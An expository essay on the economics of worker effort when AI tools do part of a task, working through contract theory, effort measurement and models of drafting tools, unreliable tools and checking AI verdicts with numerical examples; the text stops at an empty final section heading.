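# How Worker Effort Responds When AI Does Part of a Task

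## Worker effort, AI assistance and the two ways they can interact

Many workers now use AI tools that produce part of their output, such as a first draft, a block of code or a score for each job applicant. The worker decides how hard to work on the rest. Economists and computer scientists study how that decision changes as the tool does more, and how an employer can pay for effort that nobody sees. The focus here is on people who keep their jobs, so job losses matter only where they change how hard the remaining staff work.

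A recruiter hiring for a software job used to read the education and work history on each application before deciding whether to call the candidate. Now an AI tool puts a verdict next to each name. She may read less, because the verdict is usually right and further reading rarely changes her decision. She may also read more, if the tool filters out the hopeless applications and leaves her the ones that merit close reading. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested this with 181 professional recruiters and found that the effect on effort depended on how accurate the tool was.

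### Effort and assistance

Effort is the time, attention and care a worker chooses to put into a task. The worker would rather spend these on something else. Effort is a choice even when hours are fixed, since a recruiter who works from nine to five still decides how closely to read.

The AI assistance level is how much of the output the tool supplies, or how accurate its answer is, before the worker adds anything. A tool that drafts three paragraphs of a four-paragraph letter has a higher level than one that drafts only the greeting, and a tool whose verdicts are 85% accurate has a higher level than one whose verdicts are 75% accurate.

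A worker keeps adding effort until the gain from another unit no longer outweighs the burden of providing it. AI assistance and effort are substitutes if more assistance lowers this gain, so that she stops sooner, and complements if more assistance raises it, so that she continues longer. If $Q(e,a)$ is the value to the worker of what she produces with effort $e$ and assistance $a$, then $\partial^2 Q/\partial e\,\partial a$ is negative for substitutes and positive for complements.

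As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a tool the recruiter decides correctly 50 percent of the time if she skims and 80 percent if she reads for ten minutes, so reading adds 30 points. Now give her a tool whose verdict is right 75 percent of the time, and suppose that her accuracy rises to 85 percent if she also reads. Reading now adds only 10 points, so the tool is a substitute for her effort. If she stops reading as a result, her accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent, although it would have risen to 85 had she kept reading. Suppose instead that the tool gives no verdict but collects samples of each candidate's code. The samples don't help her if she skims, but they raise her accuracy to 90 percent if she reads carefully. Reading then adds 40 points, so the tool is a complement to her effort.

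Much of the theory determines by assumption whether AI assistance raises or lowers effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) adds the worker's effort to a combined contribution from skill and AI, and assumes diminishing returns to the total. In the basic version of the model, more assistance therefore always lowers the benefit of effort, and effort falls. A model that multiplied effort by the combined contribution could give the opposite result. One tool can also encourage one kind of effort while discouraging another. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) divides effort into mechanistic and creative kinds, and a more capable AI raises the return only to the mechanistic kind. Fewer people then put in any creative effort, because each hour spent on it means giving up more mechanistic output.

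Effort crowd-out is a measured fall in a worker's effort caused by AI assistance. Measuring it requires comparing workers who have the tool with similar workers who don't. Substitution describes how the tool and the task fit together, and a researcher can assume it without data.

Checking effort is the effort spent finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. The tool creates this work, so a programmer may write less and still be busy. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which programmers spent 22.4 percent of their time verifying the AI's suggestions. Software firms often track the share of suggestions that programmers accept, a measure that leaves out almost all of this work.

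### Replacing effort and replacing workers

Economists also use the word "substitution" for a machine taking over a person's job. Job loss and reduced effort can each occur without the other. A hospital could buy a diagnostic tool and keep every radiologist, but each one might look at the scans less carefully. If a company dismissed half of a department, the remaining workers might work harder, out of fear or because more now depended on each of them.

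*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a person and an AI system competing for the same task. The person can respond by learning new skills, reorganising the work or trying harder, and the incentive to do so is strongest when the contest is close. Workers gain little from trying harder if the AI already beats them on cost or if they are in no danger of being replaced. The threat of replacement may therefore raise effort in some workplaces and have no effect in others, depending on how close the contest is.

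*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) assumes that AI always exerts effort, as productively as a person would and at the same cost, except that the employer bears the cost. The employer automates because people may shirk and the AI will not, and because automating one position changes what the remaining workers can infer about each other, not because AI labour is cheaper. Each worker sees whether the previous one contributed. If the previous one did not, it must have been a human who shirked.

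### Pay when effort is out of sight

Contract theory is the branch of economics that deals with shirking. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 economics prize for their work on it, and the Nobel Prize's *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular introduction, gives the regulation of future actions as one important reason for drawing up a contract at all. The theory calls the party who pays for the work the principal and the party who does it the agent. (This "agent" is usually a person, and has nothing to do with the autonomous software that goes by the same name.)

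The agent bears the burden of effort while the principal collects most of the benefit. If the principal cannot see the effort, the agent may supply less than the principal would gladly pay for, a problem called moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that the problem also arises among equals. When students share one grade for a group project and the professor cannot tell who did what, a student may rationally leave the work to the others.

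*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which a worker can do nothing at no cost, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Doing nothing produces nothing. Moderate work produces a result worth 7 to the employer half of the time and a result worth 1 otherwise, for an average of 4. Hard work produces the result worth 7 five times out of six and the result worth 1 otherwise, for an average of 6.

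If the employer could see the worker's effort, she would pay 2 for hard work and keep 4 on average. But she sees only the result, and if she pays a flat 2, the worker does nothing and keeps the money. Her best option is to pay 3 when the result is worth 7 and nothing otherwise. Hard work then earns the worker 2.5 on average, or 0.5 after the cost of the effort. Moderate work earns 1.5 on average, which also leaves 0.5. The worker is indifferent between the two, and the theory assumes by convention that the worker chooses hard work, which the employer prefers (in practice, a slightly larger bonus would break the tie). The employer keeps 3.5 on average.

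The worker's extra 0.5 is a rent, meaning pay beyond the least that would make the job worth taking. It exists because of limited liability, the rule that pay cannot go below a floor, usually zero, so the employer cannot fine the worker for a poor result. Without the floor, the employer could pay 2.5 for a good result and take 0.5 back for a poor one. The gap between the two would still be 3, so the worker would have the same reason to work hard but would receive no rent.

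The size of the rent also depends on the outside option, which is what the worker would get by leaving the job. In the example, the outside option is zero. If another job offered 1 after the cost of effort, the employer would have to add 0.5 in flat pay to keep the worker, and the worker's total of 1 would include no rent.

Suppose the employer in this example keeps the bonus at 3 and adds an AI tool that raises the chance of a good result from moderate work from one half to two thirds. Moderate work now leaves the worker 1 and hard work still leaves 0.5, so the worker switches to moderate work. The average result falls from 6 to 5. After paying an average bonus of 2, the employer keeps 3 instead of 3.5, so the tool leaves her worse off, at least until she changes the pay. If the tool instead makes hard work certain to succeed and does nothing for moderate work, hard work leaves the worker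 1 and moderate work 0.5. The worker now prefers hard work at the same bonus, where before the two were tied.

### How researchers measure effort

Nobody observes care directly. Researchers record something that tends to go with it, and each of these stand-ins has its own blind spots.

Time is the most common measure of effort, but less time may mean either less care or faster work. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving*, studied this in 794 American school students who used algebra tutoring software. After adjusting for the difficulty of each step, they found that slower students learned more per step if they were already proficient. Among weaker students, slowness had little or a negative relation to learning, which fits with being stuck or idle. Although the study did not cover employees, office logs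 have the same ambiguity, since a quick answer may come from an expert or from someone who guessed.

Time logs also have many gaps. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of written job applications on an online platform, measures effort as the time from a worker's first click on a job post to the moment she applies, but only about 70 percent of applications have a valid time. Nearly 18 percent have no recorded click, and for 6 percent the first click came after the application. The analysis assumes these gaps are random after controlling for the observed characteristics of the applications. That may be right, but a worker who pastes in a ready-made proposal without opening the post would also have no recorded click.

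Elapsed time is even harder to interpret as a measure of effort when an AI agent works on its own, because the person may be doing something else while it runs. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) therefore uses total time only for a coding assistant that needs the programmer's constant attention. For an autonomous agent, it adds up the intervals between the agent's last action and its first action after a new instruction, when the programmer inspects the output and writes a request. This second measure misses effort spent reading along while the agent works, and overcounts effort if the programmer takes a break after the agent stops.

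Clicks and opened sources are closer measures of what a worker looked at. Dell'Acqua's platform hid the sections of each CV behind buttons and counted how many the recruiter opened. A click shows that the information was on the screen, but not whether the recruiter read it.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded three measures of effort while people judged whether statements were true. Without the AI's assessment, participants took about 48 seconds per statement, clicked the search link 42 percent of the time and reported using an outside source 69 percent of the time. With the assessment, these figures fell to 45 seconds, 37 percent and 63 percent. All three measures are imperfect, but because each fell by roughly a tenth, together they are much stronger evidence that AI assistance crowds out effort than the drop of three or four seconds alone.

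Self-reports can measure how hard work felt, which logs cannot. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had people do short everyday tasks either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o. Average completion times did not differ, but the people with AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Across tasks, time and felt effort were only weakly correlated (0.26). The researchers had excluded wrong and careless answers, so the result applies to people who did the tasks properly. It shows that completion time can miss a real change in effort. Self-reports can also be wrong. Burelli and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

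Physical signals don't depend on workers' memory, but they have other problems. Burelli and colleagues recorded brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rhythm while students programmed with and without AI. With AI, a ratio of two brain-wave bands was lower during the first task and blinking was more frequent during the second, both consistent with lower engagement. Skin conductance and heart rhythm did not distinguish the two conditions, so the study offers only weak support for measuring effort through physical signals.

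Studies of whole jobs usually measure effort by weekly hours. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey that asked workers for their total hours, their hours excluding breaks and idle time, the time AI had saved them on particular tasks, and their output on a scale where the level before AI was 100. Someone who saves two hours a week and still reports 100 is working less, while someone who reports 120 has used the saved time to produce more. These answers depend on workers' memory and don't measure how much care they put into each hour.

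Neither time spent nor average quality is therefore enough to show crowd-out. A recruiter with a good tool can make better decisions than before while being less careful, because the tool's accuracy makes up for her lapses. Her care shows in the cases the tool gets wrong. One way to observe it is a planted-error check, or sentinel task, in which the employer deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong and pays a bonus to whoever catches it. This measures how much effort people put into checking and also gives them a reason to check.

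### Four margins

Effort can change along four margins, and a finding about one may not apply to the others. The first is effort within a task, such as how much of an application a recruiter reads before she decides. The second is effort spent checking the AI's verdicts. She may check them line by line even if she no longer reads applications from scratch. The third is effort in teams, which depends on what colleagues do and on whether an AI has taken over a colleague's share of the work. The fourth is total hours. A recruiter who halves her time on each application may go home early, or her manager may send her twice as many.

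## How a worker chooses effort when a tool supplies part of the output

The recruiter in the earlier example chose between skimming an application and reading it for ten minutes. Most workers can also stop anywhere in between, and a short calculation then shows whether a tool raises or lowers their effort.

Let $B(e,a)$ be the worker's reward from effort $e$ when the tool supplies assistance $a$. It plays the part that $Q$ played above, but it covers only what reaches the worker, which may differ from what the output is worth to anyone else. Let $c(e)$ be the cost of the effort to her. She picks the effort that makes $B(e,a) - c(e)$ as large as possible, and at that point a little more effort brings in exactly as much as it costs:

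$$B_e(e,a) = c'(e)$$

Here $B_e$ is the extra reward from one more unit of effort and $c'$ is the extra cost. Now let the tool improve by a small amount $da$, and let effort respond by $de$. For the equation to keep holding, both sides must change equally, so $B_{ee}\,de + B_{ea}\,da = c''\,de$, which gives

$$\frac{de}{da} = \frac{B_{ea}}{c'' - B_{ee}}$$

The denominator is positive, because otherwise the worker would gain by working past the point where she stopped. The direction of the response therefore depends only on the sign of $B_{ea}$, the cross-derivative that separates substitutes from complements. If the reward for further effort falls steeply, or its cost rises steeply, the denominator is large and even a much better tool changes effort only a little.

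The formula covers small changes by a worker who is already putting in some effort. The direction also holds for large changes if the sign stays the same throughout. If a better tool reduces the gain from every increase in effort, including the increase from zero, the worker never responds by putting in more effort.

### One analyst, three tools

Consider a freelance analyst who writes reports and keeps everything she earns, so her reward equals her output. A report that receives $x$ units of input is worth $3x - x^2/2$ up to $x = 3$ and stays at 4.5 beyond that. Up to $x = 3$, an extra unit of input is worth $3 - x$. Without AI, the only input is her own effort, which costs her 1 per unit, so she works until an extra unit is worth 1, at an effort of 2. The report is then worth 4, and she keeps 2 after the cost of her effort.

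Now suppose a tool drafts the background section of the worker's report, which adds one unit of input, so that $x = e + 1$. She still wants a total of 2, so she supplies only 1. The report is still worth 4, and her net payoff is 3. The cross-derivative is $-1$ because each unit from the tool makes the next unit from her worth 1 less. A client who compared her reports before and after would see no effect, because she has taken the whole benefit as free time.

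A translation tool, by contrast, lets her sell every finished report to a second client, which doubles the value of whatever she writes. An extra unit of effort is now worth $2(3 - e)$, so she raises her effort to 2.5, and output increases to 8.75.

A research tool that doubles the analyst's output per unit of effort, so that $x = 2e$, resembles the translation tool, but it brings her to the flat part of the curve sooner. An extra unit of effort is now worth $2(3 - 2e)$, and she stops at an effort of 1.25, where that value has fallen to 1. The report improves to 4.375 while she works less. For any tool that multiplies effort, the cross-derivative is $p'(x) + x\,p''(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the value of output. It is positive only while a 1 percent increase in input lowers the value of an extra unit by less than 1 percent, which on the analyst's curve means below $x = 1.5$. A colleague who finds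 the work more tiresome, at a cost of 2.5 per unit, would put in 0.5 without the tool and 0.875 with it, so the same tool on the same task raises the colleague's effort and lowers the analyst's.

All of this supposes that the tool leaves the cost of effort alone. If it doesn't, cost becomes $c(e,a)$ and the rule becomes

$$\frac{de}{da} = \frac{B_{ea} - c_{ea}}{c_{ee} - B_{ee}}$$

A tool that makes each unit of effort less of a burden has a negative $c_{ea}$, which pushes effort up. Suppose the drafting tool adds only a quarter of a unit but also takes over the tedious formatting, so that the burden of each unit of the analyst's effort falls from 1 to 0.5. She now wants a total input of 2.5, so her effort rises from 2 to 2.25 while its total burden falls from 2 to about 1.1. If the units are hours, a time log would show more effort even though she would report less. If the tool instead added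 a full unit and still halved the burden, she would supply only 1.5, less than she did without the tool.

### A general model of the drafting tool

The basic model of Aouad and colleagues is a general version of the drafting tool. Total input is $x = e + h(s,a)$, where $s$ is the worker's skill and $h$ rises with both skill and assistance. Output $p(x)$ has diminishing returns, and effort costs $\gamma$ per unit. Let $x^*$ be the input at which an extra unit is worth exactly $\gamma$, which is 2 for the analyst. The worker's best effort is

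$$e^* = \max\big(x^* - h(s,a),\ 0\big)$$

and output is the larger of $p(x^*)$ and $p(h(s,a))$. Whatever skill and the tool already provide, the worker tops it up to $x^*$ and stops. While she does any work at all, each unit from the tool removes one unit of effort and output does not move. Output rises only if the tool and her skill get past $x^*$ without her. A drafting tool worth 3 units would take the analyst's effort to zero and her reports to 4.5.

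Skill and AI can reinforce each other in this model without changing the result. Suppose the tool adds $h = \sqrt{sa}$ units of output, where $s$ is the worker's skill and $a$ is the tool's strength. With $a = 1$, it adds half a unit for a worker of skill 0.25 and two units for a worker of skill 4. Under the analyst's curve and cost, the less skilled worker still chooses effort of 1.5, while the skilled one gets enough from the tool that she stops working. Evidence that experts gain more from AI therefore does not show that they work harder with it.

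### A tool that fails half the time

Now suppose the analyst's drafting tool works half the time, and the other half its draft adds nothing. She must set aside her hours before she sees the draft, so she chooses one level of effort for both cases.

| Strength of the tool when it works | Effort | Output if it works | Output if it fails | Expected output | Expected output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
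| No tool | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.375 | 3.375 | 3.875 | 2.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A stronger tool makes the analyst better off but her reports worse on average. The tool contributes half the time, so on this curve she cuts her effort by half a unit for each unit it can add, which keeps the average input at 2. But the input is well above 2 when the tool contributes and well below 2 when it doesn't. Because the curve flattens, the quality gained in the first case is smaller than the quality lost in the second.

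A small increase in the tool's strength also lowers expected output. At strength 1, the worker's total input is 2.5 when the tool works, and an extra unit is worth 0.5. When the tool fails, her input is 1.5 and an extra unit is worth 1.5. Raising the tool's strength by 0.1 adds 0.1 units only in the half of cases where it works and an extra unit is worth less, so expected output gains 0.025. But she also cuts her effort by 0.05 in every case, and that effort was worth 1 per unit on average, so expected output loses 0.05. The net loss in output is 0.025, and she saves 0.05 in effort.

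Aouad and colleagues work out when this happens in general. In their version the tool supplies assistance $\bar a$, which they call its proficiency, with probability $q$, its reliability, and supplies nothing otherwise. The answer depends on

$$A(x) = -\frac{p''(x)}{p'(x)}$$

which measures how fast, in proportion, the value of an extra unit of input is falling. (Economists use the same formula for a gambler's dislike of risk and call it absolute risk aversion.) As long as the worker still puts in some effort, a more proficient tool lowers expected output exactly when $A$ is higher at the input she has when the tool works than at the input she has when it fails. If $A$ rises with $x$ everywhere, output falls as the tool improves, at least until the worker gives up altogether. If $A$ falls with $x$ everywhere, output always rises.

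On the analyst's curve, $A$ is $1/(3-x)$, which rises with $x$. If a report is instead worth $3\ln(1+x)$, $A$ is $1/(1+x)$, which falls with $x$. Without AI, the analyst still chooses an effort of 2, and output is about 3.30. With a drafting tool that works half the time, she cuts her effort to 1.58 at strength 1 and 1.30 at strength 2, but expected output rises to 3.34 and 3.44. Effort falls on both curves, but whether output also falls depends on whether $A$ rises or falls with $x$, which is hard to see from outside.

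An equivalence that Aouad and colleagues point out gives one way to guess whether $A$ rises or falls with $x$. Suppose every useful unit of input to a report is worth 3, and the amount the report can use is unknown in advance but equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. The expected value is then exactly the analyst's first curve. $A$ rises with $x$ when the next bit of work is more likely to finish the job the longer one has been at it, as with filling in a form or proofreading a document of known length. It falls when a job that has already taken long will probably take much longer, as with hunting for an obscure bug. On that reading, unreliable tools would do the most damage to bounded, routine work. Aouad and colleagues argue that rising $A$ is natural in production, but their evidence is that some standard production functions have this property over part of their range, which is weak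 evidence about any particular job.

The effect of a very proficient tool depends on how reliable it is. If the chance that the tool fails is enough by itself to make effort worthwhile, that is, if $(1-q)\,p'(h(s,0)) \ge \gamma$, the worker never stops working and output never recovers. This is true of the analyst, whose effort stays at 1 and expected output at 3.5 beyond strength 2, however good the drafts become. With a tool that works 80 percent of the time, she stops working at strength 2.5, where expected output is also 3.5. After that, a better tool can only raise output, which reaches 3.6 at strength 3, still below the 4 she managed alone.

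The loss can also be larger. Suppose a task is worth 1 when complete and proportionally less when partly done, the worker's effort cost for the whole task is 0.7, and a tool does either all of it or none. If the tool works 30 percent of the time, the worker's effort is useful the other 70 percent, which just covers its cost. By convention, an indifferent worker does the whole task, so output is 1. If the tool improves to 40 percent, her effort is useful only 60 percent of the time, so she stops working and the improvement reduces output to 0.4 on average. Aouad and colleagues use tasks of this kind to prove that almost all of the output can be lost.

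The worker is choosing rationally in all of these cases. If she keeps the whole value of her output, a better tool can never leave her worse off, because she could always ignore the improvement. When her output falls, it is because she values the effort she saves more than the output she loses. Lower output becomes a problem when somebody else has a claim on it, such as an employer who pays by the hour or who gives the worker only a share of what she produces.

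The result also depends on the analyst choosing her effort before she sees the draft. If she sees it first, she adds 1 unit when a draft of strength 1 works and 2 when it fails, and every report is worth 4. Her average effort is still 1.5, but she now puts more of it into reports whose drafts failed. Aouad and colleagues prove that when workers see the AI's output perfectly, a more proficient AI never lowers expected output. If workers can only partly tell good drafts from bad, some of the loss remains.

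Skill can then have the opposite effect from the one in the basic model. In the earlier example, the task has an effort cost of 0.7 and the tool works 40 percent of the time. A novice who cannot tell whether the tool has succeeded leaves the whole task to it. An expert who can tell steps in the 60 percent of the time that it fails, and so works more than the novice.

### An AI that can help with the work or do all of it

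The drafting tool gives the worker no way to use it that would make her own effort more valuable. Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, considers an AI that offers both uses at once. The worker is a student who can either do an assignment, with AI speeding up the laborious parts, or hand the whole thing over. If he does it with effort $x$ and skill $s$, his payoff is

$$\pi\,(qx)^{\eta}\,s^{1-\eta} - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

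where $q$ is now the quality of the AI, $\pi$ is how much he cares about the result, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is how far the task rests on effort as opposed to skill. If he hands it over, he exerts no effort, learns nothing and receives $\pi q \bar y$, where $\bar y$ is what an AI of quality 1 produces by itself.

If the student does the work, his best effort is

$$x^* = s\left(\frac{\pi\,\eta\,q^{\eta}}{s}\right)^{1/(2-\eta)}$$

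which rises with $q$. This AI multiplies effort just as the analyst's research tool did, but Davies's output curve has no ceiling. A 1 percent increase in input lowers the value of an extra unit by only $1-\eta$ percent, which is always less than 1, so AI and effort are complements at every level of effort above zero.

A better AI also makes delegating the task more attractive. The payoff from working grows in proportion to $q^{2\eta/(2-\eta)}$ and the payoff from delegating in proportion to $q$, so the payoff from working grows at least as fast only if $\eta$ is at least two thirds. For a task that depends equally on effort and skill ($\eta = 1/2$), with $\pi = 1$ and $\bar y = 2$, a student of skill 8 puts in effort of 1.26 when the AI's quality is 1. His effort rises to 1.5 at a quality of about 1.7, then drops to zero because he delegates the task. A student of skill 27 raises his effort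 from 1.89 at quality 1 to 2.38 at quality 2, and would not delegate until quality reached about 19.

A study of the less skilled student would classify the AI as a complement if it compared effort at quality 1 and 1.5, but as a substitute if it compared effort at quality 1 and 2. The cross-derivative rule still holds, but it has to cover the large step from no effort to some effort as well as small changes in effort, and here the two have opposite signs.

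Davies mainly studies a teacher who can choose the tasks but cannot forbid AI or change how much students care. The teacher wants as much effort as possible, because effort builds skill in this model. To keep a weak student from delegating, she has to give him tasks that depend more on skill and less on effort, so he keeps working but puts in less effort. Davies proves that better AI lowers effort in the redesigned course for students below a certain skill level and raises it for those above, and that this level rises as AI improves. With $\pi = 1$ and $\bar y = 2$, a student of skill 5 works harder at AI quality 1 than at quality 2, and a student of skill 15 does the reverse. A student of skill 7 works hardest at quality 2 and least at quality 3. An employer who assigns work but cannot see effort has much the same problem, although unlike the teacher she can usually change the pay.

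The two models also differ on how skill affects effort. In the basic model of Aouad and colleagues, skill substitutes for effort, so more skilled workers try less hard than less skilled ones. In Davies's model, skill makes effort more productive, so able students try at least as hard as less able ones. Comparing how hard experts and novices work on the same task without AI would be a reasonable first check on which model suits a given job.

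### How much depends on the assumptions

The starkest results above assume a constant cost per unit of effort. This suits a worker who could always spend the next hour on something equally valuable. If the cost of each additional unit rises as she tires, she reduces her effort by less than the tool contributes. Suppose the analyst's cost of effort is $e^2/4$, which again leads her to choose an effort of 2 without AI. A reliable drafting tool of strength 1 now lowers her effort to 1.33, rather than to 1 as it did with a constant cost, and her report improves from 4 to 4.28.

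The unreliable tool does far less harm under the same rising cost of effort. As the tool gets stronger, expected output first rises to about 4.05 and then falls to 3.94, compared with 3.5 under constant cost. Aouad and colleagues find that output can still fall under rising costs, but only under a stricter condition on $A$. In their simulations the losses shrink only slightly, but the cost curves there are nearly straight. For very tiring work, the unreliable tool seems to me a smaller worry than their headline suggests.

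Neither model lets the worker move effort from one task to another. Aouad and colleagues model a single task, and the student in Davies's model faces a series of assignments but decides how hard to work on each one separately. In most jobs, effort saved on one task can go to another. Suppose the analyst has a fixed working day of 4 units to divide between two reports, each with the original curve, and the reliable drafting tool of strength 1 helps with only one of them. Without the tool, she gives each report 2 units. With it, she gives 1.5 to the assisted report and 2.5 to the other, which makes an extra unit worth the same on both. Each report is then worth 4.375 instead of 4. A study of the assisted report alone would find that AI had reduced her effort by a quarter, though her total effort is unchanged. Aouad and colleagues mention a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a worker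 divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, some of which machines can take over.

The model also assumes that an extra unit of output is worth as much to a worker who already has plenty as to one who has little. But people who become better off may prefer to take some of the gain as rest, which economists call an income effect. The translation tool raised the analyst's effort from 2 to 2.5 because she valued the second client's money as much as the first's. If she instead cares about percentage gains, her reward might be 4 times the logarithm of output, and she would again choose an effort of 2 without AI. A tool that doubles her output then adds the same amount to her reward however hard she works, so the cross-derivative is zero and her effort stays at 2.

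The terms of payment can also make a tool a substitute for effort, and more abruptly. Suppose the client pays 4 for any report worth at least 4 and nothing for further quality. With a tool that doubles the value of whatever she writes, the analyst can meet the standard with an effort of 0.76 and has no reason to do more. The tool still multiplies her output, but it substitutes for her effort because the rule concerns her reward, which stops rising at 4.

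Some models leave out the worker's choice of effort because they assume that AI displaces human work. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) study how accurate an AI system a firm should buy. They convert each level of accuracy into a share of human working time saved, because a more accurate system leaves people less uncertainty to resolve. The last few points of accuracy are very expensive, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and keep people for the rest. At the level of the single firm, about 11 percent of the pay for tasks that computer vision could perform is worth automating. The model estimates how much work remains for people but not how carefully they will do it, since it assumes that more accuracy reduces human time.

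## How much people check an AI's answer as the AI gets more accurate

The drafting tools above did some of the work, and the worker chose how much to add. Many AI tools instead give an answer, such as a verdict on a job applicant, and the worker chooses how much to investigate for herself before acting on it. She has less reason to check a more accurate tool, but whether the final decisions get worse depends mostly on how good her checking was to begin with.

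### Who has the last word

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an employer who can give the final decision either to a person or to an AI. For example, a hiring manager has several candidates and doesn't yet know what any of them is worth. By putting in effort, she learns this with probability $e$. The AI learns it with probability $E$, at no cost. If neither learns anything, the company hires nobody, because a blind choice would be worse.

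The manager and the employer prefer different candidates. The employer's favourite is worth $B$ to the employer and $\beta b$ to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth $b$ to her and $\alpha B$ to the employer. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the manager and employer agree. The AI recommends the employer's favourite.

If the manager makes the final decision, she hires her favourite candidate when she knows who that is, and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation if there is one. Identifying her favourite is then worth $(1 - E\beta)b$ to her, which is the value of hiring that candidate minus what she would expect from relying on the AI. If the AI makes the final decision, her knowledge matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so identifying her favourite is worth $(1-E)b$. This is never more than $(1 - E\beta)b$, so she works at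 least as hard when she decides. A better AI lowers her effort in either case.

For example, suppose effort $e$ lowers the manager's payoff by $e^2/2$, so she chooses effort equal to the value of learning to her. Let $b = 0.6$, $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, and suppose the AI learns the candidates' worth half the time.

| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
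| No AI | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| AI decides | 0.30 | 0.635 |
| Manager decides, with the AI's recommendation | 0.36 | 0.644 |
| Manager decides, and the AI recommends people she dislikes | 0.54 | 0.670 |

In the last row, the AI recommends a candidate worth 0.8 to the employer instead of 1, and worth only a fifth as much to the manager as her own favourite. She works nearly as hard as she would without AI, because if she fails to find her own candidate, she has to settle for one she doesn't want. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". It motivates her only if she makes the final decision. If the AI decides, her effort counts only when the AI has no recommendation, so the quality of its recommendations doesn't affect how hard she works.

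The employer gains a little here, but the manager's payoff, after the cost of effort, falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The model assumes that she never quits, but a manager with a good outside option might leave or ask for more money.

A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose the AI decides, the manager and the employer agree on everything, and the manager would always find the best candidate if she worked alone ($b = 1$). If the AI learns the answer with probability $E$, the employer's payoff is $E + (1-E)^2$. This is 1 without AI, 0.75 when the AI learns the answer half the time, and 1 again when the AI is perfect. But if the manager alone would succeed only half the time ($b = 0.5$), the payoff is $(1+E^2)/2$, which always rises as the AI improves. The employer loses when the AI displaces a person who was nearly always right. Dell'Acqua's model has the same feature in a stronger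 form.

### When a check is worth its cost

The manager above chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has an answer. In Dell'Acqua's model for the recruiter experiment, the recruiter sees the AI's score before deciding whether to check.

The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1. For a qualified candidate its density is $a s^{a-1}$, and for an unqualified one it is $a(1-s)^{a-1}$. The number $a$ is the AI's precision. At $a = 1$ every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As $a$ grows, the scores of qualified candidates bunch up near 1 and those of unqualified candidates near 0. If a share $p$ of candidates is qualified, a candidate with score $s$ is qualified with probability

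$$P = \frac{s^{a-1}p}{s^{a-1}p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

The recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Checking the candidate always reveals the truth but reduces her payoff by $C$, which is less than one half, so she ends up with $1 - C$. If she doesn't check, she picks the more likely verdict and is right with probability $P$ or $1-P$, whichever is larger. So she checks only when $P$ is between $C$ and $1-C$.

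Suppose half of the candidates are qualified and a check costs 0.2, so the worker checks whenever $P$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. At $a = 1$, $P$ is always one half, so she checks everyone and never makes a mistake.

At $a = 2$, $P$ equals the score, and every score is equally likely across all candidates. She checks the 60 percent of candidates who score between 0.2 and 0.8. For the other 40 percent, she follows the AI and is right 90 percent of the time on average, so her overall accuracy is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9$, or 96 percent.

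At $a = 3$, $P$ is between 0.2 and 0.8 only for scores between one third and two thirds, which include 7 in 27 candidates, or about 26 percent. She makes a mistake only when an unqualified candidate scores above two thirds or a qualified one scores below one third. This happens in 1 of 27 cases, so her accuracy is about 96.3 percent.

Checking falls steadily as the AI improves, while the recruiter's accuracy falls to a low of about 95.6 percent near $a = 2.3$ and then recovers. Dell'Acqua proves that a recruiter who would check everyone without an AI cannot be as accurate with an imperfect one. Any useful AI gives some scores extreme enough that she skips the check, and a few of those scores are misleading. She still gains, because her accuracy minus the effort of checking rises from 0.80 to 0.84 to 0.91.

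This result depends heavily on the assumption that a check never errs. If a check gives the right answer only with probability $r$, she checks when $P$ is between $1 - r + C$ and $r - C$. The table keeps $C$ at 0.2 and shows the share of candidates she checks, followed by her accuracy.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Checks never err | Checks right 90% of the time | Checks right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
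| 50% ($a=1$) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 90% | 100%, 75% |
| 75% ($a=2$) | 60%, 96% | 40%, 87% | 10%, 77% |
| 87.5% ($a=3$) | 26%, 96% | 16%, 92% | 4%, 88% |

If checks are right 90 percent of the time, the weaker AI lowers the worker's accuracy from 90 to 87 percent, but the stronger one raises it to 92. Dell'Acqua expects a more realistic model to produce this J-shape, rather than the U-shape that results from perfect checks. If checks are right only 75 percent of the time, both tools raise the worker's accuracy, the stronger one by much more. Only tools weaker than these would lower it. One that is right about 65 percent of the time would reduce it to 69 percent.

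Dell'Acqua's second theorem also assumes that a check is always right. Under that assumption, recruiters who underrate the AI make better decisions, because distrust only leads them to check more. In the last column of the table, where checks can be wrong, a recruiter who distrusted the stronger AI enough to check every candidate would be right 75 percent of the time instead of 88.

### The recruiter experiment

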